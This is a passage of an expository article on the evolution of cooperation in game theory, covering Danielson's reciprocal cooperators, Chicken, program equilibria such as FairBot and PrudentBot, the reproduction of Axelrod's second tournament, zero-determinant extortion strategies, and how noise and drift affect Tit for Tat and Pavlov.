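Danielson's argument is stronger for the population that remains after the defectors have gone. In the tolerant population, about 18% are still unconditional cooperators at that point. They do exactly as well as the conditional cooperators, so chance alone could make them more common, and once they exceed half the population, a defector would outscore everyone. Darwen and Yao's naive cooperators had the same weakness. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by exploiting unconditional cooperators whenever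 they appear.

Philipps accepts that the argument has force but objects to applying it to people rather than rabbits and foxes. He says it would then mean getting rid of careless people to deprive profiteers of income, or asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. He finds similar reasoning in Jeremy Bentham's defence of usury, which held that usurers benefit society by shaking people out of their sluggishness. Bentham's argument was influential in Germany, where the original criminal code of 1871 did not mention usury, though this soon changed.

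Philipps thinks such cases show that the attempt to deduce morality from rationality has failed. He still sees value in Danielson's work, because people use the same pattern of argument in law and politics. The dispute is therefore about morality as well as population dynamics. Danielson can be right that exploiting unconditional cooperators makes defectors less common, and Gauthier can also be right that it wrongs the people exploited. The moral question is more pressing when those people could never have reciprocated.

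### Chicken and the success of bullies

Danielson also ran his agents in Chicken, which he considered as important as the prisoner's dilemma. In the original game, two drivers speed toward each other and whoever swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both die. Mutual defection is therefore the worst outcome for both, and the order of payoffs is T > R > S > P. With the values used above, a lone cooperator gets 1 and two defectors get 0.

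Philipps gives two kinds of situation with this structure. One is ruinous competition, in which either competitor can survive by giving way but loses ground. The other is a shared good, such as a dike that protects two farms. If one farmer repairs it before a storm, both farms are safe, so each wants the other to do it. If neither does, both lose everything.

In Chicken, the best reply to a cooperator is to defect, which earns 3 instead of 2, and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, which earns 1 instead of 0. A player that can predict the other's move and always makes the best reply therefore defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors. Philipps calls this player the Bully. Its behavior would be irrational in the prisoner's dilemma, but it works well in Chicken, and a player seeking only a higher payoff has no reason to avoid it.

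Being predictable has different consequences in the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can get the other to cooperate by credibly promising to cooperate, provided that the other is willing to reciprocate. In Chicken, a player can do so by credibly threatening to defect. An unconditional defector gets 3 against a Bully, because the Bully gives way. When players can read one another's dispositions, those committed to doing harm can thus benefit, as in Parfit's island example.

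The conditional cooperator's counterpart in Chicken is not very attractive either. Philipps calls it the Righteous and gives the example of a driver who enters an intersection on a green light despite seeing another car coming from the side. He suggests that lawmakers may have more reason to intervene in Chicken situations than in prisoner's dilemmas, because fewer types in Chicken are both moral and rational.

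### Rules about rules

Philipps noticed that Gauthier's rule and Danielson's differ in kind as well as in content. Gauthier's rule depends on what the other player does. Danielson's depends on what rule the other player follows, and it cannot be written as a response to moves alone. Philipps arranged such rules in levels:

- At level zero, a player simply cooperates or defects, which gives 2 rules.
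- At level one, a player has a reply to each of those moves, which gives 2² = 4 rules: the unconditional cooperator, the conditional cooperator, the bully and the unconditional defector.
- At level two, a player has a reply to each of the four level-one rules, which gives 2⁴ = 16 rules.
- At level three, a player has a reply to each of those sixteen, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules.

One more level would bring the number to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has 19,729 digits. Any rule can be rewritten at a higher level. At level two, for example, Gauthier's rule is to cooperate with the two types that cooperate with cooperators and defect against the other two. The table lists four level-two rules by their reply to each level-one rule.

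| Rule | To unconditional cooperator | To conditional cooperator | To bully | To unconditional defector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Conditional cooperator** | C | C | D | D |
| **Bully** | D | D | C | C |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | D | C | D | D |
| **Second-degree bully** | D | C | D | C |

Philipps treats these rows as chromosomes and breeds them as a genetic algorithm would. He starts with plain cooperation and plain defection, which at level one are CC and DD. The first letter is the reply to a cooperator and the second is the reply to a defector. Cutting both strings in the middle and swapping the ends produces CD, which is Gauthier's rule, and DC, the bully. At level two, these become CCDD and DDCC, the first two rows of the table. Cutting those after the first letter and swapping the ends produces DCDD, which is Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, and CDCC, which Philipps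 expects to do badly.

Two rounds of crossover can therefore turn unconditional cooperation and defection into Danielson's rule. This shows only that crossover can produce the rule, because Philipps chose the crossover points and did not report a simulation in which the rule evolved. The derivation does explain why the reciprocal cooperator, a moral agent in Danielson's view, resembles the second-degree bully in the table. They differ only in how they treat an unconditional defector. The best reply to a defector is to defect in the prisoner's dilemma and to give way in Chicken.

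Philipps wanted more than fitness to decide which rules survive. He proposed testing new rules in competition, judging them by moral standards from outside the simulation, and breeding those that pass, as long as they are robust enough to compete. Finocchiaro and Mathias later took a similar approach, selecting players for both their own score and mutual cooperation.

The levels also make replies to Danielson possible. A level-three player who thinks the reciprocal cooperator is a moral monster could defect on reciprocal cooperators and cooperate with everyone else. Philipps concedes that such a sweeping rule looks unreasonable, but thinks more specialized versions could survive with support from others, in a division of labor. He conjectures, but does not prove, that morality and rationality coincide only temporarily, because a player can always move up to a level where they differ again.

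### Two reciprocal cooperators and the deadlock

The tournament table gives two reciprocal cooperators 2 points each when they meet, but it is not obvious that they would earn them. Each cooperates only if the other's cooperation depends on its own, so each must work out what the other will do before it can decide, and neither can decide first. According to Philipps, two conditional cooperators can reach cooperation more easily because either can safely cooperate and rely on the other to follow. A reciprocal cooperator that commits itself to cooperating, however, becomes an unconditional cooperator, which the other will exploit.

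If two reciprocal cooperators end up defecting on each other, their rule's total falls from 8 to 7, the same as the conditional cooperator's. In a population, reciprocal cooperators do even worse as they spread, and they outscore conditional cooperators only while they are rarer than the unconditional cooperators they exploit.

Philipps uses the deadlock to question whether Danielson's rule is the more rational one. He argues that being ready to exploit others gives them good reason for distrust and wastes time. He cites Max Weber's observation that American department stores prospered by offering fixed low prices, which buyers could rely on without bargaining, and that they first adopted this policy for religious and moral reasons.

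To end the deadlock, Philipps proposes a default rule. If two players follow the same rule and it does not determine what they should do, they cooperate. Danielson had already suggested a more restricted version. Philipps first considered Kant's categorical imperative, but thought its meaning too unclear to program. He sums up his own default as "Birds of a feather flock together" and admits that it is morally ambiguous, since it also lets crooks cooperate with one another.

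### Program equilibrium

Computer scientists and logicians have since studied the same problem as a game between programs. Each player submits a program that can read the other's source code and then chooses a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. Against this program, a copy gets 2 and any other submission gets at most 1. It solves the deadlock much as Philipps's default does, but it is fragile, because two versions that differ only by an extra space will defect on each other.

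A more robust approach uses proof instead of comparison. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) presents the argument for a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof, in a fixed formal system, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The formal system can verify this from the code, so it can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself. A proof of P therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. Neither has to run the other's code, so the argument avoids the regress.

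FairBot is a version of Gauthier's conditional cooperator, because it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator after easily proving that the other will cooperate. The counterpart of Danielson's agent is PrudentBot, which appears in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), a paper that grew out of a 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot exploits it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. It therefore gets all the payoffs in the tournament table's row for Danielson's agent, without a default rule.

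The proof doesn't apply to real programs, which can't search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) solves this by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so two FairBots with a large enough limit still cooperate.

Another solution is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates outright, and every program back up the chain copies that move, so both cooperate. A defector gets 1 + 2ε on average against this program, so cooperating is the better reply when ε is below one half. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this program and the proof-based ones also cooperate with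 each other.

These results show that transparent programs can cooperate in a single game, as Danielson claimed, even when their code differs. They do not show that selection would produce such cooperation, since people designed all these programs. They also do not identify a best rule, since FairBot and PrudentBot both sustain cooperation, and two unconditional defectors are also a program equilibrium.

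### Competition among reciprocators

Danielson later took up this last problem of which reciprocal rule, if any, would win. The 1998 volume *Modeling Rationality, Morality, and Evolution* includes a model in which, according to Orr, Danielson let strategies borrow parts of other successful strategies, much as crossover does, rather than simply copying successful strategies while others died out. Orr considered this an improvement on Axelrod's 1987 paper.

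Two other chapters in the volume suggest that we should not expect a single winner. Orr reports that one, by Burkholder, defends Axelrod's theorem that no kind of player is best regardless of the other players. In the other, Marinoff entered twenty strategies in repeated games of 1,000 rounds. One family of strategies opened with 100 random moves to test the opponent, then chose the most profitable way to play. These did well against every type except their own. When two of them met, each spent the opening rounds testing random play, could not recognize its own kind, and tended to end up in mutual defection. Similarly, the reciprocal cooperator without a default rule is good at finding exploitable partners but bad at dealing with copies of itself.

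Danielson returned to the question in *Competition among cooperators* (2002), where he used agent-based models of several games to test a conjecture by the economists Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan. They had shown that a wide variety of reciprocal preferences can survive evolutionary pressure, and conjectured that fewer would survive if the reciprocators had to compete with one another. Danielson confirmed that reciprocity is necessary for the best cooperative outcome but found that it is not sufficient.

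Danielson describes three patterns in the competition, which did not reliably select one kind of reciprocator. In the first, populations raced toward what he calls the "moral high ground". In the second, preferences kept changing in unstable cycles. The third appeared when he built the mechanisms of reciprocity into the agents, and hierarchies formed in which some cooperators exploited others. This resembles Philipps's levels, where every rule for dealing with cooperators can be exploited by a further rule. Danielson concluded that if reciprocity is a basic mechanism of cooperation, the interactions that evolve around it will probably be complex, suboptimal and resistant to change.

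He also wanted other people to be able to run such models themselves. The Evolving Artificial Moral Ecologies group, which he headed at the University of British Columbia, put interactive simulators online, including those behind his own 1998 chapter and one by Brian Skyrms. The 2002 models are harder to check, since the CoMSES catalogue of agent-based models lists a mathematical and a narrative description of them but no available code. Anyone who wants to know which assumptions produced the cycles and hierarchies would have to rebuild the models from the text.

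## Axelrod's tournament rerun with 272 strategies

No code survives from Danielson's 2002 models, and only some survives from Axelrod's two tournaments, whose results he published in 1980. Only the published report remains from the first tournament. For the second, a University of Michigan website holds the entries in one file of Fortran code, but not the final version of the program that ran them against each other. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the entries working again in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Their results show how much of Tit for Tat's victory came from the rule itself, and how much from luck and the other entrants.

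### The rankings of 1980

Axelrod's first tournament had fourteen entries plus a program that moved at random. Every match lasted exactly 200 rounds, so two programs that cooperated throughout earned 600 points each. The table gives the average points per match of the eight highest scorers, and the points each earned against two lower-ranked entries, Graaskamp and Downing. The figures come from Axelrod's full results, as reprinted in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015).

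| Program | Average per match | Against Graaskamp | Against Downing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit for Tat | 504 | 597 | 597 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 310 | 601 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 433 | 158 |
| Grofman | 482 | 376 | 309 |
| Shubik | 481 | 348 | 271 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 478 | 319 | 200 |
| Friedman | 473 | 307 | 207 |
| Davis | 472 | 307 | 194 |

These eight scored within a few points of 600 against one another, so their ranking depended on how they did against the other strategies. Axelrod called Graaskamp and Downing "kingmakers" because they affected that ranking the most. Tit for Tat finished only 61 points ahead of Tideman and Chieruzzi over fifteen matches, and it scored 287 more than they did against Graaskamp alone.

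Rapoport and colleagues used the same scores to run a tournament with a different format. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, sent each group's winner to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible draws. Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%, and Stein and Rapoport's won 25%.

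Both of those programs defected in the last two rounds, but Axelrod still counted them as nice because he disregarded the last few moves. Against Tit for Tat, such a program gets 3 points in each of the first 198 rounds, then 5, then 1, for a total of 600, while Tit for Tat gets 595. A single point could decide a final between nice programs, so the 11% reflects the value of knowing when a match will end more than any serious weakness in Tit for Tat. Rapoport and colleagues have a stronger argument that the ranking depends on what the organiser counts, since Tit for Tat won no matches and came last of the fifteen by that measure.

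### Rebuilding the second tournament

The second tournament had 63 programs, including the random one, and Axelrod no longer told entrants how long the matches would be. Knight and colleagues changed the programs' Fortran code only where modern compilers required it. They wrote software that passes each program the state of the match and plays the move it returns, so they never had to rewrite any strategy from a description.

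The rerun required working out one of the match lengths. Axelrod reported that each pair played five matches averaging 151 moves, but he listed only four lengths: 63, 77, 151 and 308. These add up to 599 of the 755 total moves, which leaves 156 for the fifth match. If Axelrod rounded the average, the missing length could be anything from 154 to 158, which would hardly matter.

They also found a bug in Champion, the entry that had come second in 1980, named after its author, Danny Champion. The program cooperates for ten moves and plays Tit for Tat for the next fifteen. After that, it defects only if the opponent has just defected and has cooperated less than 60% of the time, and a random draw also comes up for defection. The code never reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves, so the count could carry over from one match to the next and make an uncooperative opponent appear more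 cooperative than it was. Nobody knows whether this affected the 1980 result. When Knight and colleagues corrected the bug, Champion fell from second place to twelfth.

Axelrod ran his tournament once, averaging only over the five matches each pair played. Knight and colleagues ran their 272-strategy version 25,000 times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine every chance move. The table shows some of the leading entries.

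| Entry | Rank in 1980 | Rank in reproduction | Average score per move | Share of runs won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit for Tat (Anatol Rapoport) | 1 | 1 | 2.878 | 63.2% |
| Champion (Danny Champion) | 2 | 12 | 2.791 | 0% |
| k42r (Otto Borufsen) | 3 | 2 | 2.861 | 31.4% |
| k49r (Rob Cave) | 4 | 4 | 2.826 | 0% |
| k44r (William Adams) | 5 | 3 | 2.826 | 0.4% |
| k75r (Paul Harrington) | 8 | 5 | 2.826 | 2.3% |

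Tit for Tat was the most likely winner, but a different strategy won with more than a third of the seeds, usually Borufsen's program, k42r. With different random numbers in 1980, Axelrod might have spent the following years explaining the success of k42r instead. It plays much like Tit for Tat but can break out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and switches to defection if the opponent seems to be moving at random or defecting most of the time.

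The reproduced ranking was close to the original. Forty of the 63 entries changed places, but usually by no more than three, and the same program came last. Axelrod also found in 1980 that a program's scores against five opponents predicted its overall average, explaining 98% of the variance. In the reproduction, scores against the same five explain 96%.

### Why the original field suited Tit for Tat

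The new opponents came from the Axelrod-Python library, a free collection of strategies that anyone can add to. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2016) write in *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* that they built it because researchers had been announcing new strategies for decades, often without publishing code and after testing them only against opponents they had chosen themselves. Axelrod's second tournament was the only well-known one whose entries' source code was available in full. By 2016 the library had 136 strategies, several of them written by a 15-year-old school student. Each has a test that checks whether it behaves as its author intended.

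By 2025 the library contained 209 strategies that had not been in Axelrod's tournament. Knight and colleagues played all 272 strategies against each other and kept the results of every pairing. From those results they could calculate who would have won each of the 78,760,605 tournaments possible if Axelrod had received one, two, three or four of the 209 as extra entries.

| Extra entries | Tournaments | Won by Tit for Tat | Won by k42r |
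| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% |

Knight and colleagues do not explain the rise at four extra entries. The added strategies won none of the tournaments with one extra entry and under 2% of those with four. Adding a few strategies did not displace Tit for Tat while the 1980 entries made up most of the field.

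The original field was unusually friendly. Its programs cooperated in 75% of moves on average, and the leading ones cooperated almost perfectly with one another. Only programs in the bottom 14% of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Many entrants knew that Tit for Tat had won before and wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. Against such opponents, a program that never defects first and promptly returns cooperation scores close to 3 points a move in most matches and has little need for more elaborate defences.

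When all 272 strategies played one another, the average rate of cooperation was 63%, and Tit for Tat did not make the top sixteen. Strategies that a computer had produced by trial and error took eleven of the top thirteen places. The best of the 1980 entries was k42r, in sixteenth place. The leaders cooperated with one another but took advantage of weaker opponents.

Noise, a small chance that a move is switched to its opposite, also changed the rankings. It hurts Tit for Tat, which retaliates against accidental defections. With 1% noise among the original 63 entries, cooperation fell from 75% to 65% of moves, and k42r came tenth, ahead of Tit for Tat. The winner cooperated slightly less than the average program. In the field of 272, the best-placed 1980 entry came fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%, so some designs that had not stood out in Axelrod's noise-free tournament coped well with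 errors. Their designers had no reason to plan for noise and might have done better if the rules had mentioned it.

### How the trained strategies were made

*Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Marc Harper and colleagues, describes most of the computer-made winners. The overall winner in 2025 was a lookup table that they evolved by the same basic method Axelrod used in 1987. Both tables have 64 entries, but Axelrod's covered the last three rounds, while this one covers the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two and the player's own last two. Harper and colleagues found that tables with some record of the opening generally did better than tables without one.

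They also evolved finite automata, probabilistic versions of automata, and small neural networks that take in facts such as the opponent's last two moves and its total number of defections. Each population had forty players and evolved for 500 generations, with the best ten players surviving each time. For lookup tables that contain probabilities of cooperating instead of fixed moves, they used particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidates through the possible settings, each drawn toward the best settings that it and the others have found so far.

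Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times. The eleven highest scorers were all trained strategies, and Tit for Tat never won. The top trained players did not defect first, cooperated with strong opponents and quickly punished poor ones. Selection rewarded only points, yet against this varied field it produced mostly cooperative players. Unconditional defection won about 162 of its 175 matches, but none of the strategies with the most wins reached the top fifteen by score.

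These players had an advantage because they had trained on an earlier version of the collection that supplied most of their opponents. Their success among the 272 strategies does not show that they would win against unfamiliar opponents. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) varied the field much more. They drew a random set of between 3 and 195 strategies 11,400 times, and ran each set through tournaments with fixed and uncertain match lengths, each with and without noise. No strategy did well in all four kinds of tournament.

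Axelrod drew four pieces of advice from his tournaments: do not envy the opponent's score, do not defect first, return both cooperation and defection, and do not be too clever. Glynatsi and colleagues kept the second for long or noise-free matches. They qualified the third, recommending quick retaliation in short matches and more forgiveness where there is noise. They reversed the other two, finding that complexity helps, as does a little envy, meaning a readiness to exploit an opponent that allows it. They also recommended adapting to the field, because winners in most kinds of tournament cooperated about as often as the average entrant.

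Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that this last point explains Tit for Tat's early success, since copying the opponent keeps its cooperation rate near the average. The reproduction gives this idea only limited support. Tit for Tat cooperated in 92% of its moves there, against 75% for the field, because it copied opponents that cooperated with it much more often than with one another. Winners often cooperated about half the time after an opponent had exploited them, but across all entrants, strategies that were more forgiving in this way tended to rank worse.

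### Zero-determinant strategies

In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player can fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does. Decades of tournaments had not revealed this. Press and Dyson called such rules zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant in their proof that the player makes equal to zero. A shorter argument gives the same result.

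Suppose X and Y play for a very long time. Let a be the share of rounds in which both cooperate, b the share in which only X does, c the share in which only Y does, and d the share in which neither does. X's rule consists of four probabilities of cooperating in the next round, p₁ to p₄, one for each of these outcomes. X cooperates in a share a + b of all rounds. Every round but the first follows another, so this share must also equal ap₁ + bp₂ + cp₃ + dp₄. Therefore, whatever Y does,

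a(p₁ − 1) + b(p₂ − 1) + cp₃ + dp₄ = 0.

X can choose the four probabilities so that this equation says something about the scores. Suppose X wants three times as much as Y of whatever they earn above the mutual-defection payoff of 1. With the usual payoffs, X's average score minus 1 is 2a − b + 4c, and Y's is 2a + 4b − c. X's aim is for the first to be three times the second, which means

−4a − 13b + 7c = 0.

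Dividing by 26 gives valid probabilities: p₁ = 1 − 4/26 = 11/13, p₂ = 1 − 13/26 = 1/2, p₃ = 7/26 and p₄ = 0. X cooperates about 85% of the time after mutual cooperation, 50% after Y has exploited it, 27% after it has exploited Y, and never after mutual defection.

Y can now raise its own score only by raising X's by three times as much. If Y always defects, both end up with 1. Y's best reply is to cooperate in every round, which gives Y 21/11, or about 1.91, and X 41/11, or about 3.73. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, give these scores for any extortion factor χ, not just 3, as (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ) for Y and (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) for X. At χ = 1 both get 3, and Tit for Tat is one rule that enforces equal scores.

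A related rule fixes the opponent's score outright. Adami and Hintze use the probabilities 0.99, 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, which give every opponent an average score of 2.

### Extortioners in a population

Press and Dyson concluded that a player that only adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score will give in to extortion. That holds for a pair of players, but in a population extortioners also meet one another. Two extortioners soon reach mutual defection, and because neither cooperates after that, they keep earning 1 point each per round.

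In the example with a factor of 3, everyone in a population of extortioners earns 1, but a lone unconditional cooperator earns 1.91, so even the most exploitable player possible can invade. If these are the only two types, replicator dynamics settle with extortioners at 4/9 of the population. Tit for Tat forces both players' scores to be equal, and the extortioner's relation allows equal scores only if both get 1. In a population of extortioners and Tit for Tat players, extortioners therefore earn 1 from everyone while Tit for Tat players earn 3 from one another, so extortion dies out from any starting share.

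Adami and Hintze found the same with their rule that holds opponents to 2 points. Against Pavlov, it earns about 2.45 and wins every match. But Pavlov players earn 3 from one another, and they drove the rule to extinction even when it started with 90% of the population. Adami and Hintze also started 1,024 agents with this rule and let its probabilities mutate. Over about 500 generations, it evolved into a generous cooperator, although the original rule would have beaten that cooperator in a contest without mutation.

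Extortion works better for players that can recognise their own kind. Adami and Hintze gave their rule a tag so that its carriers cooperated with one another and held everyone else to 2 points. The rule could then displace unconditional defectors from any starting share above 20%. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be short-lived, because other players would evolve to fake the tag. A strategy can also identify its own kind by its moves. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (2018), Knight, Harper and colleagues bred strategies to take over populations. Some evolved a "handshake", a fixed opening sequence that only their copies complete. These were the best at resisting invaders, while strategies bred for total score were the best at invading.

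Extortioners can also succeed when they rarely or never meet each other. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies*, found that extortion succeeds in very small populations. In a population of two, a player's only opponent is also its only rival, so outscoring that opponent is enough to succeed. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, considered two separate populations that play only against each other, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it. Extortion can take hold in whichever population evolves more slowly, because the faster one adapts to its partners' current strategies, and the best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate.

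In larger single populations, Stewart and Plotkin found that selection favours generous zero-determinant strategies. These also enforce a linear relation, but the player using them bears the larger share of any shortfall from full cooperation. Populations free to evolve any strategy that remembers one round spent a disproportionate amount of time near the generous ones. In the rebuilt tournament, Knight and colleagues added the strategies from a 2012 tournament by Stewart and Plotkin to the 1980 field. A generous zero-determinant strategy came first, ahead of k42r, and Tit for Tat came fourth.

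## How mistakes and random drift change which strategies survive

When Tit for Tat won in 1980, every program made the moves its author intended. But people and animals sometimes slip or misread each other, and one slip is enough to spoil a match between two copies of Tit for Tat.

### One mistake between two Tit for Tat players

Suppose both players are cooperating and Row defects by accident in the second round.

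| Round | Row | Column | Row's points | Column's points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | D (mistake) | C | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | C | D | 0 | 5 |

In round 3, Column copies the defection, while Row copies Column's last move and cooperates. From then on they take turns exploiting each other, and each averages 2.5 points a round. Because each player copies the other's last move, only another mistake can end the alternation.

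Another mistake restores mutual cooperation only half the time, when the player due to defect cooperates by accident. If the player due to cooperate defects by accident, both keep defecting until a further mistake restarts the alternation.

Let each move go wrong with a small probability ε. An alternating pair switches to mutual cooperation with a probability of about ε per round, and to mutual defection with the same probability. A pair in mutual cooperation or mutual defection goes back to alternating with a probability of about 2ε, because either player's mistake is enough. In the long run these flows balance only if the pair spends half its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. Each player's average is then

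¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

When two Tit for Tat players sometimes make mistakes, their probability of cooperating falls toward 50% whatever the error rate, and rarer mistakes only delay the decline. At a 1% error rate, the probability is still 68% in round fifty. In Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, the mathematician Karl Sigmund points out that a player choosing at random would do just as well. Hoffmann reports that Tit for Tat still came first when Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance of misperception. However, its rivals were not designed for mistakes either.

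### How much to forgive

One remedy is to retaliate less often. Tit for Two Tats defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. According to Discover, it would have won Axelrod's first tournament if anyone had entered it. It finished twenty-fourth in the second because some programs there defected every other round. Such a program earns 5 and 3 points in alternating rounds against Tit for Two Tats and never triggers retaliation.

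Generous Tit for Tat forgives at random, so a partner cannot tell which defections will go unpunished. It always answers cooperation with cooperation, and it answers a defection with cooperation with probability q. The two checks used earlier for Tit for Tat give the largest safe value of q in a long game:

- A constant defector gets T when forgiven and P otherwise, an average of qT + (1 − q)P. This is no more than R if q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).
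- An alternating defector gets T in one round. In the next it cooperates, and gets R if forgiven and S if not. Its average is no more than R if q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

Generous Tit for Tat therefore forgives with probability

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

At the standard payoffs, the two limits on forgiveness are 1/3 and 1/2. Generous Tit for Tat uses the lower one, so it forgives one defection in three. After a mistake, each player in turn retaliates with probability 2/3, so there are two retaliations on average before cooperation returns. With 1% errors, two generous players average about 2.97 points a round, while two Tit for Tat players average 2.25. The Swedish scientist Per Molander had already arrived at the one-third figure in the early 1980s.

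### The simulation of 1992

Selection does not necessarily produce generosity, even when generosity is good for a group. Sigmund and his former student Martin Nowak tested this with a hundred strategies drawn at random, some more forgiving than others, and let those that scored well reproduce. In their first runs, the generous strategies took over. Nowak then discovered that his random number generator was biased and had produced strategies like Tit for Tat too often. With an unbiased generator, unconditional defection won every time.

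Adding Tit for Tat, at only 1% of the starting population, reversed the earlier result. For about a hundred generations defectors still dominated, and Tit for Tat nearly went extinct. But once the defectors had wiped out the players they could exploit, they had only each other and a few retaliators left to play against, and Tit for Tat spread. Generous Tit for Tat then replaced it and was firmly established by about generation 300.

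Strict retaliators had to come before generous ones because they can spread among defectors from a much smaller share of the population. Against a constant defector, Tit for Tat loses only the opening round, but Generous Tit for Tat earns 2/3 of a point a round and gives the defector 7/3. Generous players need more than a third of the population to outscore defectors, while in a long game Tit for Tat needs only a very small share. Once Tit for Tat is common, mistakes hurt it most. With 1% errors, a lone generous player among Tit for Tat players earns about 2.92 a round, against their 2.25. Sigmund compared Tit for Tat to a police force, which is good to have but not good to be part of.

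The outcome depended heavily on the initial mix. If a program draws both response probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, only one strategy in 400 has both within 0.05 of Tit for Tat's, so most samples of a hundred contain none. Sigmund also doubted that Generous Tit for Tat would last, since a wider set of strategies, such as ones with longer memories, could unsettle it.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

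One such strategy is Pavlov, which Golbeck used as a starting population. It is also called win-stay, lose-shift, because it repeats a move that scored 3 or 5 and otherwise switches. The 1992 players responded only to their partner's last move, but Pavlov also responds to its own.

Suppose Row and Column are both Pavlov players who have been cooperating, and Row defects by mistake. Row scores 5 and defects again, while Column scores 0 and switches to defection. In the next round both defect and score 1, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

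In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund describe simulations with mixed populations of probabilistic strategies, in which mutation kept introducing new ones. Pavlov did unexpectedly well. They attribute this to its ability to correct occasional mistakes and exploit unconditional cooperators, both advantages over Tit for Tat. When a Pavlov player accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator, it scores 5 and keeps defecting until another mistake occurs. The cooperator gets nothing in those rounds and averages about 1.5 over a long game.

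Pavlov and Danielson's reciprocal cooperator both exploit unconditional cooperators, but Pavlov starts only after defecting by mistake, while the reciprocal cooperator is designed to do so. Nowak and Sigmund explain that this exploitation is beneficial because unconditional cooperators make it easier for defectors to spread when they become common. Danielson gives the same reason in answer to the charge that his agent was a moral monster.

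However, Pavlov is weak against defectors. It cooperates after each round of mutual defection and is then exploited, so a constant defector alternates between earning T and P, for an average of (T + P)/2. Pavlov players earn about R per round from one another, so they resist the defector only if R > (T + P)/2. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, both sides equal 3. The defector earns its 5 first, so it comes out slightly ahead in any game that may end, and mistakes between Pavlov players increase its advantage.

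The problem disappears if Pavlov cooperates after mutual defection only 90% of the time. A constant defector then averages 2.89 instead of 3, and Pavlov players take only slightly longer to recover from a mistake. The strategies in the 1993 simulations were probabilistic, so this kind of adjustment could evolve.

Pavlov also depends on both players moving at once. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, when players take turns, every stable cooperative strategy with one round of memory has to randomize, and none is evolutionarily stable. Cooperation therefore tends to evolve less often in the turn-taking game, although the difference is smaller than this result suggests.

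### Drift without mistakes

Without mistakes, the ability to retaliate can disappear by chance, as it did in Hourigan and Eck's populations. Unconditional cooperators become common among Tit for Tat players, and defectors can then enter.

In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen simulate this process with T = 4, the usual values for the other payoffs, and a 75% chance of another round, so games last four rounds on average. A defector averages 4 points a round against an unconditional cooperator and 1.75 against Tit for Tat. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than 5/9 of the population, a defector earns more than the 3 points a round that the others earn.

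A variant with no advantage or disadvantage keeps the same share of the population on average. In a population of 512, a single unconditional cooperator starts with a share of 1/512, so its descendants reach 5/9 of the population by chance alone about once in 284 attempts. That is rare, but mutation keeps introducing new unconditional cooperators.

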